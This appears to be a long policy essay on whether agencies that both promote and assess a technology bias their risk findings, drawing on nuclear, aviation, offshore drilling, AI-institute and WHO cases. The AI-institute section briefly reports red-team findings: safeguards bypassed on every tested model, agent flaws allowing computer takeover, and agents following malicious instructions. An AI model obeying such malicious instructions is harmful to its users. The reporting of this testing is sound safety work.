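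In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to estimate the odds and consequences of a major accident. The commission's general manager hoped the study would "bury" the 1957 report. James Ramey, a commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, at first wanted to restrict any work on consequences, and said he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life. The commissioners gave full approval in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. He had done little of the detailed analysis by then, but that September he told Congress that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable". Wellock, also a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, drew on a notebook kept by a staff member who helped Rasmussen.

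His method, which engineers still use, combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as no cooling water reaching the core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken valves, pumps and power supplies that could cause it. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through the safeguards that might or might not stop it. Analysts then assign a probability to each part and combine the probabilities.

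Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in every 100 times operators need it. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose the pumps share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 times. The chance of losing both pumps rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, 11 times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks the shared power supply will produce a precise figure that is far too low.

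The draft *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, came out in August 1974 after nearly 60 experts had worked on it. It estimated the chance of an accident at one in 17,000 a year for each reactor, far above the one in a million that experts had assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the huge pipe breaks that the commission had planned for. The officials who commissioned the study wanted reassurance, but it exposed weaknesses in their own rules because they had hired an outsider, Rasmussen, whose method gave results they could not predict.

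The estimated consequences, however, were low, and the executive summary emphasized them, comparing nuclear accidents with plane crashes and other familiar dangers. Ramey had pushed for such comparisons from the start. Engineers know the rate of plane crashes well, but Rasmussen's figures were very uncertain, so the comparison made the nuclear estimates look firmer than they were. In November 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff sent comments on the draft. Their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) included sections on reservations about the method and on the team's treatment of uncertainty.

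### Splitting the commission

Congress was already breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). A separate Energy Research and Development Administration took over the promotional and weapons work.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations made the case for splitting the Atomic Energy Commission in its report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The committee described growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the nuclear industry and developing technology for it, and called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the commission spent $9 million on regulation and $230 million on developing civilian reactors. By 1974 spending on regulation had grown to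 $54 million, or 14% of the combined total.

Those figures support the complaint less clearly than the committee suggested. The number of plants, including those only ordered or announced, rose from 104 to 247 over the same five years. Regulatory spending per plant therefore more than doubled, before adjusting for inflation, while the commission still had both jobs, though it may still have been too little. Congress also had reasons for the law besides the conflict of interest. Much of the committee's report concerned energy research, for which President Nixon had proposed a single agency in June 1973. He pressed Congress again that November as the energy shortage worsened.

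The senators recognized that putting regulators in a separate agency would not by itself make them independent. Under the original bill, the new regulator would have relied on the development agency or outside contractors for its safety research. The committee gave the regulator its own research office and a right to the development agency's information, so that it could check the agency's claims.

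Yet the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote nuclear power, published the final version of WASH-1400 in October 1975. In a press release, it called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and put the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. After a congressman complained about the executive summary, the commission asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to chair a review. His group included a researcher from the electricity industry's institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who doubted that anyone could yet prove meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience had shown.

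In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the Reactor Safety Study's method but found that the study had "greatly understated" the error bounds on its probabilities. It relied on too little data, dealt inadequately with common-cause failures and sometimes used the wrong statistics. Other choices pushed its risk estimates up, such as giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The reviewers couldn't say whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, or by how much the study had understated the uncertainty.

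That charge is different from saying the study made reactors look too safe. Lewis told the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, in an episode called *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk. The electricity industry's researchers thought the figures probably overstated it. The reviewers agreed on far more than they disputed, and according to the *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study could not have understated the risk by more than a factor of four.

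For a catastrophic risk, though, the width of the uncertainty can matter as much as the central estimate. A government that believes the chance is close to one in 17,000 can decide how much safety equipment is worth buying. If the true figure might be ten times higher, it has reason to spend more, because it can't risk learning that from an accident. An assessor who understates the uncertainty can therefore mislead a government even if the central estimate is about right.

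In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. The commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the new policy to Congress and noted Lewis's opinion that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe and did not belong with the report.

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Lewis and his colleagues had warned in 1978 that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. When they gave that warning, the United States had had a separate nuclear regulator for more than three years.

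### Aviation, offshore drilling and Fukushima

Other governments and agencies have followed a similar pattern. After a disaster, critics blame the dual mandate, and politicians split the agency or rewrite its duties. The evidence that promotion caused the disaster is usually weaker than the evidence in the Atomic Energy Commission's files.

From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty both to keep American aviation safe and to encourage it. In May 1996 a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* reports that critics accused the agency of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and that the transportation secretary asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate. Accident investigators partly blamed the agency for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression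 in the plane's type of cargo hold. This shows that the safety rule was weak, but not that the dual mandate was the cause, because an agency with no duty to promote airlines can also reject a rule as too expensive.

The U.S. Congress's *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* has a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", but the heading overstates what changed. The U.S. Code (2011) made safety and security the highest priorities but still listed "encouraging and developing" civil aeronautics among the aims that the head of the FAA must consider. The FAA also still both promotes and regulates commercial space travel, as the Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* points out.

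The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a leak that lasted 87 days. The commission that President Obama appointed to investigate concluded that pressure for revenue and faster permits had repeatedly taken priority over safety. The agency had considered making companies adopt safety-management systems since the early 1990s, but required them only after the spill. The Interior Department split the service, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

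That delay fits the theory that a regulator neglects prevention when its other work brings in visible revenue. It also fits simpler explanations. Oil companies opposed the requirement, the agency had few inspectors, and Congress and successive presidents wanted more domestic oil.

In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy and industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, a parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. It found that the regulators had known for years that a large tsunami could cut off the plant's power, and had not made the company act. Another utility, Chubu Electric, disclosed in 2011 that the agency had asked it to arrange favourable questions at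 a public meeting about one of its plants. A safety regulator would have no reason to ask for this unless it had taken on the job of winning public support. In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry.

In Japan, as at the Atomic Energy Commission, investigators found officials managing public opinion. The Japanese case is weaker evidence about what would have prevented the accident. Many of the agency's officials had careers in the same ministry as the promoters, and the utilities knew far more about their plants than the regulators did. Shared outlook and dependence on the industry for facts could therefore have produced the same failure even if regulation had been organised differently.

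### How much does the dual mandate explain?

These cases are a poor sample because people examine an agency's mandate after a disaster, and hardly anyone writes a history of an agency that promoted an industry and regulated it competently. If half of all safety regulators had dual mandates and those mandates had no effect on accidents, half of the agencies in charge when disasters struck would still have had a dual mandate, and investigators would have found a conflict of interest in each.

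Legislatures tend to ask an agency to promote a technology when it is new and they badly want it to succeed. New technologies are often more dangerous, and an eager government may tolerate lax safety whoever writes the rules. Splitting the agency would not make the technology less new or the government less eager. If, as Stigler argued, industries shape regulation because they have more at stake than the public, they can lobby a separate regulator too.

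The FAA is a rough test of what happens when a regulator loses its duty to promote an industry, because Congress removed most of that duty in 1996 and the agency went on regulating airliners. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. A US House committee that investigated the crashes criticised the agency's oversight and the conflicts of interest that delegation created. Congress had pushed the agency to delegate more in a law it passed a few weeks before the first crash. The crashes show that a regulator that has lost most of its promotional duty can still depend on the industry for information and come under pressure to approve its products quickly. They can't show that the 1996 reform did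 nothing, since American airlines became much safer over the same period for many reasons.

Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) uses the scores that George W. Bush's administration gave to federal programmes to compare agencies that only regulated with those that also had other purposes. The agencies with several purposes did worse on average. This is better evidence than a list of disasters because the comparison includes agencies without well-known failures. But the scores measured how well officials ran their programmes, not how many accidents they prevented, and "other purposes" covers much more than promoting an industry.

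Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service and doubted that its structure explained the Deepwater Horizon spill. Its safety and revenue staff already worked largely apart, so splitting the agency formalised a separation that had not prevented the accident. The agency's leniency matched what elected politicians wanted at the time. He also pointed out that splitting an agency causes problems when its jobs depend on each other, because the staff who lease a stretch of seabed need to know whether anyone can drill there safely.

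The law professor Eric Biber had made a related argument in a 2009 article, that agencies with too many goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure or that interfere with their main mission, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Land agencies, for example, can count the timber they sell more easily than the wildlife they protect. But dividing the goals between agencies only moves the conflict to whoever has to choose between them, such as a president, a legislature or a court. Biber therefore also considered leaving an agency intact and giving another one the right to monitor it or comment on its decisions. Similar outside scrutiny worked on WASH-1400. The separate regulator endorsed the report's misleading summary until a group with varied views examined it.

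A duty to promote a technology can affect what an agency tells the public. Atomic Energy Commission records show that officials held back an estimate because it would damage the industry. It is much less certain whether such a duty makes accidents more likely, since the Three Mile Island accident happened under a separate nuclear regulator, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX after Congress had cut back the agency's duty to promote aviation. The effect on what an agency tells the public is more relevant to a body that only writes assessments, because those assessments are all it produces.

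### The American and British AI institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit to test advanced models, and in 2025 both governments renamed them and changed their tasks. Neither institute regulates companies, so neither could fully repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict. They produce the kind of technical evidence that assessment bodies rely on.

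In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and to stop working on bias and freedom of speech. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI and announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic on the same day. But the government did not give the institute itself a duty to promote AI.

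The institute's later work doesn't suggest that it stopped reporting bad news. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said that models were rapidly getting better at carrying out cyber-attacks and that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined. The report also covered the risk of people losing control of AI systems, which the institute's new name might have seemed to exclude. The institute also houses the staff who support the International AI Safety Report.

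The American change came closer to creating a dual mandate. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American business, renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI systems. He made it the industry's main government contact for testing, and asked it to develop voluntary standards, assess national security risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. It was also to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. These duties come from Lutnick's announcement, not a statute, so another secretary could change them just as easily.

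The centre still looks for dangers in American products. In September 2025 OpenAI said the centre's researchers had found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. A few weeks later the centre published an evaluation concluding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In one test, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models.

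The results may well be accurate, since the centre described its tests and other researchers can run DeepSeek's downloadable models themselves. But OpenAI announced the flaws in its own product after fixing them, while the centre itself publicised the weaknesses of a foreign rival. Security researchers normally let a company repair a flaw before anyone reveals it, which may fully explain the difference. However, a body with a duty to help American AI companies would also have reason to handle the findings this way, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart unless it commits in advance to publishing the same tests for every developer.

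## Does the IAEA's dual mandate bias its account of nuclear risk?

The United States and Japan both separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but the IAEA still has both a duty to promote atomic energy and the power to set safety standards. Under Article II of its Statute, the agency must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Its safety standards apply to its own operations and to projects it assists, and otherwise only where governments ask for them.

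### Technology in return for inspection

Governments gave the IAEA both promotion and control because each made the other acceptable. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would share nuclear technology for peaceful use, and governments adopted its Statute three years later. A country could get help with a research reactor or with training physicists, and in return it let inspectors check that the help was not going into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended this exchange. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, and the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology. An agency that only inspected would have had much less to offer them.

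The Statute also gives countries with large nuclear industries a strong position. The Board of Governors must include the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced member from any region those ten leave out. The Board appoints the director general and recommends the budget, and the full membership must approve both. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but the countries with the most to lose from bad news about nuclear power still have a large say over who runs the agency and what it can spend.

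### Four estimates of one accident

The most serious charge of bias concerns the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in 134 emergency workers, and 28 of them died that year. Most of the expected deaths are from cancers that appear decades later and look the same as any other cancer, so scientists have to estimate them:

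predicted deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk of death per unit of dose

Researchers estimate the risk mainly from studies of survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. They measure dose in sieverts, or in thousandths of a sievert (mSv). Multiplying the number of people by their average dose gives a collective dose in person-sieverts, so 1,000 people who each receive 1 mSv have a collective dose of one person-sievert. The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Scientists call this the linear no-threshold model.

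The Chernobyl Forum, which the IAEA had set up with seven other UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, announced its findings in September 2005. Its joint news release, WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), began by stating that "up to 4000 people could eventually die of radiation exposure" from the accident. The estimate covered about 600,000 people: 200,000 emergency workers from 1986 and 1987, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas.

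The following April the WHO published its full health report, and UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* put the death toll at up to 9,000. The WHO's estimate also covered about 5 million people in less contaminated parts of the same three countries.

The same month, scientists led by Elisabeth Cardis of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, published an estimate for almost all of Europe. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* predicted about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000.

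The critics had their own report, *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), which predicted 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. Rebecca Harms, a Green member of the European Parliament, commissioned and financed it.

The last two columns of the table follow from these figures. For the first three rows, the collective dose is the number of people multiplied by the average dose that Cardis and her colleagues listed.

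| Estimate | People counted | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Predicted cancer deaths | Deaths per 100 person-sieverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | 600,000 most exposed | 40,000 | Up to 4,000 | 10 |
| WHO, 2006 | About 6 million in three countries | 84,000 | Up to 9,000 | 11 |
| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | 570 million in Europe | 285,000 | 16,000 | 6 |
| Fairlie and Sumner, 2006 | Whole world | 600,000 | 30,000 to 60,000 | 5 to 10 |

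The highest figure, Fairlie and Sumner's upper estimate, is 15 times the lowest, the Forum's 4,000. Both use the same risk per unit of dose, but Fairlie and Sumner's collective dose is also 15 times the Forum's, so the whole gap comes from which people and doses each counted. Fairlie and Sumner's lower estimate uses half that risk per unit of dose.

Fairlie and Sumner disagreed with the IARC scientists about both how dangerous the radiation was and how much of it Europeans had received. The IARC team used a newer risk model, which roughly halved the number of deaths per unit of dose. At the older rate, they would have predicted about 28,500 deaths. They also used a smaller total dose for Europe, 285,000 person-sieverts. Fairlie and Sumner used about 534,000, which was 89% of their worldwide total. The IARC total stops at 2005, but later doses would add only about 50,000 person-sieverts.

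### Which people should count?

An estimate can leave out most of Europe for legitimate scientific reasons. Over 20 years the average European received about 0.5 mSv from Chernobyl and 20 mSv from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays. Nobody can measure the effect of such a small addition. If the linear model fails at very low doses, the true toll could be much lower than 16,000, or higher. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations the IAEA follows, advised against calculating deaths from tiny doses to very large populations.

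Observation cannot settle the matter either. *Cancers after Chornobyl* reports on a group from contaminated parts of Ukraine's Zhytomyr and Kyiv regions that numbered 360,700 people in 1986. By 2016 the researchers had found 450 thyroid cancers where they expected 347.5, but no overall excess among 26,979 cancers. The group's average external dose was 22.4 mSv, which makes a collective dose of about 8,000 person-sieverts. At the Forum's rate, that implies about 800 extra deaths over a lifetime. These would be too few to detect among so many cancers, so researchers could expect to find no overall excess whether or not the prediction was right.

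The right population to count depends on what a government wants to know. The Forum addressed its digest to Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, partly to help them plan health spending, and for that purpose it made sense to concentrate on the people at greatest risk. A government deciding whether to build reactors needs to know the total harm an accident could do, including harm spread thinly across a continent. The news release's subtitle, "the true scale of the accident", suggests an estimate of total harm, but its headline number covered only the people at greatest risk.

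The Chernobyl Forum's digest, *Chernobyl's Legacy*, covers the other 5 million people only with a percentage, describing any increase in their cancer deaths as speculative and likely to be under 1%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* converts this into deaths. About a million of the 5 million would die of cancer anyway, so a 1% increase could mean up to 10,000 more deaths, more than twice the headline figure.

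### Why the agencies led with 4,000

The news release presented the 4,000 figure as one of several "new numbers" from more than 100 scientists. According to Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation*, it came from a 1996 paper by seven scientists. Cardis, the lead author, said they had never meant it to make headlines ten years later. The paper also contained the larger estimate of about 9,000, and IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Chernobyl Fatalities?* reports that a figure of about 8,650 was presented at an IAEA conference in 1996. The IAEA had published the larger number nine years before it helped to launch a report with the smaller one, so it had not suppressed it.

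There is some direct evidence about why. openDemocracy quotes an IAEA spokeswoman who called it "a bold action" to put out a figure so far below what most people believed. Atomic Energy Commission officials had also considered how the public would react to a number, though they withheld theirs. The full 2005 release explained whom the figure covered, but many people did not read that far. The physicist Richard Garwin pointed out in *The Real Toll Of Chernobyl Remains Hidden In Background Noise* (2006) that a New York Times editorial had described the 4,000 correctly but was headlined "Chernobyl's Reduced Impact".

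The Forum may also have had a public health motive for reassuring people. Its experts considered damage to mental health the accident's largest public health problem, and blamed it partly on a lack of accurate information. Around 350,000 people had been moved from their homes, and many who stayed believed that radiation had doomed them. A doctor with no stake in nuclear power might have wanted to reassure them too. The WHO has no duty to promote nuclear power, yet the manager of its radiation programme, Michael Repacholi, called the Forum's work "a reassuring message".

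Critics also chose their comparisons to suit their case. In the summary of *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*, Fairlie and Sumner said their prediction was 7 to 15 times the official one, although theirs covered the world and the official one covered 600,000 people. They blamed the policy-making bodies of the IAEA and the WHO for leaving out the rest of Europe, but did not accuse the Forum's scientists of getting the science wrong. Greenpeace went much further, using Belarusian cancer statistics to predict about 93,000 deaths, according to the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation safety specialists.

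### The thyroid cancers

The IAEA's response to the first cancers is better evidence of bias in its scientific judgement than the dispute over death tolls, because the facts later became clear. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006) describes an IAEA-led team's visit to the contaminated areas in 1990, at the Soviet government's request. Doctors in Belarus and Ukraine told the team about exposed children with thyroid cancer, which is normally very rare in children, but the team apparently did not follow up the cases. It reported only that a detectable increase might appear in the future.

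Two letters in the journal *Nature* reported the increase in 1992. According to Baverstock and Williams, senior IAEA officials remained hostile to such findings for several years. By 1995 the risk in some parts of Belarus was around 200 times the normal level, and by 2005 doctors had recorded about 4,000 cases. Few of the patients had died, since surgeons can usually cure the disease. But Baverstock and Williams argue that the delay in accepting the increase also delayed help to the affected countries.

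They suggest that an agency with a duty to promote nuclear technology and close links to the industry would not have welcomed evidence that an accident caused cancer. Scientists also had ordinary reasons to doubt the link. Swedish researchers had found no significant thyroid cancer risk in patients given radioactive iodine, and many scientists outside the IAEA thought the Belarusian cancers had appeared too soon. The Swedish studies included almost no children, who turned out to be far more sensitive. These doubts can explain the 1990 team's mistake, but they are a weaker excuse for hostility after the evidence had begun to build up.

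Baverstock and Williams were not neutral, because they had both signed one of the 1992 letters. But they also criticised the WHO. They thought its headquarters had spent most of a $20 million programme on unproductive pilot projects and on equipment and training, while its European office ran a separate, poorly funded thyroid project. So an organisation can handle a disaster badly even if it has no duty to promote the technology that caused it.

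They thought perhaps the biggest failure was the widespread belief that the IAEA wanted to play down the accident. After a UN mission in 2001, planners had proposed an International Chernobyl Research Board, where dissenting scientists could have argued with the official bodies. The IAEA instead initiated the narrower Chernobyl Forum. The IAEA's mandate gave sceptics a reason to discount the Forum's conclusions before reading them, and the choice of headline gave them another reason.

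### The agreement between the WHO and the IAEA

Some campaigners believe that the IAEA can stop the WHO from publishing on radiation. They point to a 1959 agreement between the two organisations, the text of which appears in the IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958). An organisation planning a programme in which the other has a substantial interest must consult it "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". Another article lets each withhold confidential information, and a third commits them to avoid duplicating statistics.

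Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy* says the consultation clause restricts what the WHO can report on Chernobyl, and covers a group of protesters who wanted the WHO to regain its independence. A petition published by NIRS, an American antinuclear group, demanded that the organisations drop the article on statistics.

The agreement's text does not support the claim of a veto. The clause requires consultation, applies equally to both sides and does not state what happens if they disagree. The same article recognises the IAEA's primary responsibility for atomic energy, but "without prejudice to" the WHO's right to carry out health work, including research. *WHO-IAEA conspiracy*, a wiki entry critical of the campaigners, points out that the campaigners usually leave this part out. The WHO denies that the agreement makes it subordinate. Either organisation can end the agreement with six months'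 notice.

The record since then fits the WHO's reply better than the campaigners' claim. While the agreement was in force, the WHO published the figure of 9,000 and its cancer agency published 16,000. This does not rule out less direct influence. Baverstock and Williams thought the WHO had accepted the IAEA's leading role in investigating the health effects of nuclear accidents. A health body that habitually lets another organisation lead may investigate less, even if nobody forbids it to publish.

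### A committee that only assesses radiation

The UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when many countries feared the fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Scientists from about 30 member states estimate how much radiation people receive and what harm it does. UNSCEAR has no duty to promote nuclear power and does not weigh radiation's dangers against the economic benefits of reactors. It leaves safety standards to the IAEA, which draws on UNSCEAR's findings. If the duty to promote nuclear power had seriously distorted the IAEA's science, UNSCEAR should describe nuclear accidents as noticeably more harmful than the IAEA does.

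UNSCEAR's findings on Chernobyl do not suggest that the IAEA's dual mandate biased its account of the risk. The Chernobyl Forum, which the IAEA convened, produced dose estimates for Belarus, Russia and Ukraine that agreed with those UNSCEAR published in 2000. In its 2008 report, UNSCEAR refused to predict deaths among people who had received low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable, so it was more cautious about the death toll than the IAEA was. UNSCEAR (2017) reviewed about 19,000 thyroid cancers among people from the affected areas who had been under 18 in 1986. It attributed roughly a quarter of them to the accident, with a range of at least 7% to 50%. That is close to 5,000 cases, compared with the 4,000 that the Forum had attributed to the accident a decade earlier.

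The two bodies also agreed about Fukushima. UNSCEAR said in its 2013 report that it did not expect a discernible rise in cancer among the public, and the IAEA reached a similar view in 2015, relying partly on UNSCEAR's work. By "discernible" UNSCEAR meant large enough to show up in health statistics, so its conclusion did not rule out some additional cases. The WHO published a more worrying estimate in 2013, using cautious assumptions about the early doses. It estimated that girls exposed as infants in the worst-affected area had a lifetime risk of thyroid cancer up to 70% higher than normal, though the normal risk is low.

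The IAEA also criticised the nuclear industry's supporters. In the foreword to its 2015 report on the Fukushima accident, its director general, Yukiya Amano, blamed the accident partly on a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's plants were too safe for such an accident.

UNSCEAR is not a fully independent check on the IAEA. It was a member of the Chernobyl Forum, whose chairman, Burton Bennett, had presented UNSCEAR's assessment of the worldwide dose at the IAEA's 1996 conference. Many of its member states have nuclear industries, and its scientists belong to the same profession as the IAEA's. UNSCEAR's agreement with the IAEA makes it less likely that the IAEA's promotional duty changed the scientific findings, but both could have made the same mistake.

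UNSCEAR's refusal to predict deaths also had a drawback, because anyone could calculate a death toll from its published collective dose. The News International's *Chernobyl's ongoing toll* explains that a 2016 update of the TORCH report took an UNSCEAR figure of 400,000 person-sieverts, applied a risk of 10% per sievert and arrived at 40,000 deaths. UNSCEAR gave no number for fear of misleading people, but this left them to choose between the IAEA's number and Greenpeace's. The IARC scientists gave governments more to work with by publishing a central estimate with a wide range, explaining its assumptions and warning that it showed only the order of magnitude.

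### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. The agency would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits, apply safety standards and restrict how companies deployed the systems. They did not propose that it also promote AI. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the following month that he would welcome an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

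The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe copied more of the original bargain in a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". The United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and keep specialised AI chips away from states that might undermine the arrangement. Sharing benefits could give countries without leading AI companies a reason to cooperate, as help with reactors did in the 1950s.

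An agency can offer that help without a general duty to promote the technology. It could, for example, provide cheap computing power for hospitals and universities in countries that accepted inspection. The agency's managers would still want the programme to succeed, and might be tempted to choose a reassuring headline after an accident. Governments could reduce the temptation by leaving risk assessment to another organisation. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) name radiation as a field where governments needed a shared scientific understanding before they could cooperate. For advanced AI they recommend a yearly risk assessment led mainly by independent scientists, an arrangement closer to UNSCEAR than to the IAEA.

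## What do the World Health Organization's disputes show?

Critics suspected the IAEA of playing down the dangers of a technology it had a duty to promote. The WHO has no technology to promote, but in 2010 critics accused it of exaggerating the danger of a new influenza virus, to the benefit of drug companies.

### Secret advisers in the 2009 pandemic

The H1N1 virus, or swine flu, began spreading between countries in April 2009. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, declared an international emergency on 25 April and a pandemic on 11 June, both on the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Some governments had agreed to buy vaccine once the WHO declared a pandemic, so the June declaration had commercial consequences.

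The WHO named only the committee's chair, John Mackenzie. A spokesman said secrecy protected the members from outside influence. In June 2010 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, an investigation by the journalists Cohen and Carter (2010). They pointed out that the WHO published the names of its standing vaccine advisers, and asked whether it thought those advisers were open to influence. The secrecy also hurt the vaccine advisers, because journalists blamed them for decisions the advisers had not made.

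Cohen and Carter's best-documented finding concerned WHO guidance from 2004, which told countries that wanted to use antiviral drugs in a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, an influenza expert, wrote that guidance while Roche, which made the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy. Two experts who wrote other parts of the document had also taken money from drug companies. The experts said that they had declared their interests to the WHO or that it required such declarations, but the WHO did not publish any declarations with the guidance and refused to release them when the BMJ asked.

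The evidence for Tamiflu was also weaker than a reader of the guidance might have thought. Pekka Kurki, who helped assess the drug for the European medicines regulator, told the journalists that its effects were clear but "not very impressive", and that trials had not shown whether it prevented serious complications. Preventing those complications would be the main reason to stockpile it.

None of this proves that the payments changed the advice. Officials who feared a pandemic had a reason to want a drug in reserve even if nobody was paying them. In 1999 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving a similar drug, Relenza, but the agency's managers approved it. According to the statistician who had reviewed the drug, the managers wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic.

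Cohen and Carter's interviewees disagreed about how the WHO should treat experts with industry ties. Karl Nicholson, who wrote part of the 2004 document, argued that these experts hold some of the most relevant knowledge, so excluding them would deprive the WHO of new information. Barbara Mintzes, who studied drug promotion, would have consulted them but kept them off any committee that makes decisions. Her proposal answers most of Nicholson's objection, because an expert can tell a committee what a trial found without voting on what governments should buy.

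### What the independent review found

Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired a review of the WHO's response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which the WHO published as *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). His committee held its hearings in public and had unrestricted access to the WHO's internal documents. It found no malfeasance and no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence the WHO's decisions.

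The timing counts against the accusation. The WHO waited to declare a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions, whereas a company with vaccine to sell would have wanted it to move sooner. The early evidence was also frightening. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. The US president's advisers, who did not answer to the WHO, also overestimated the danger. In August 2009 they described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the middle of that range proved about five times too high.

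Fineberg's committee attributed the WHO's caution to the public health ethos of erring on the side of safety. That ethos is also a bias, though not a corrupt one, and people who have spent their careers preventing deaths are likely to have it. Governments could have pushed the WHO to be less cautious. When the Emergency Committee discussed declaring a pandemic, representatives of eight countries with large outbreaks joined the meeting so that it could consider their reservations.

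The committee did find serious faults in how the WHO had behaved:

- **Names:** the WHO kept its advisers anonymous for more than a year, which fed the suspicion that it had something to hide.
- **Interests:** it was slow to deal with advisers' links to industry and had no sufficiently open procedure for doing so.
- **Definition:** one of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on how far a disease spread. Staff removed the phrase in May 2009 without explanation, and critics concluded that the WHO had lowered the bar.
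- **Replies:** accusations appeared in the press in July 2009, but the WHO did not answer them until December.

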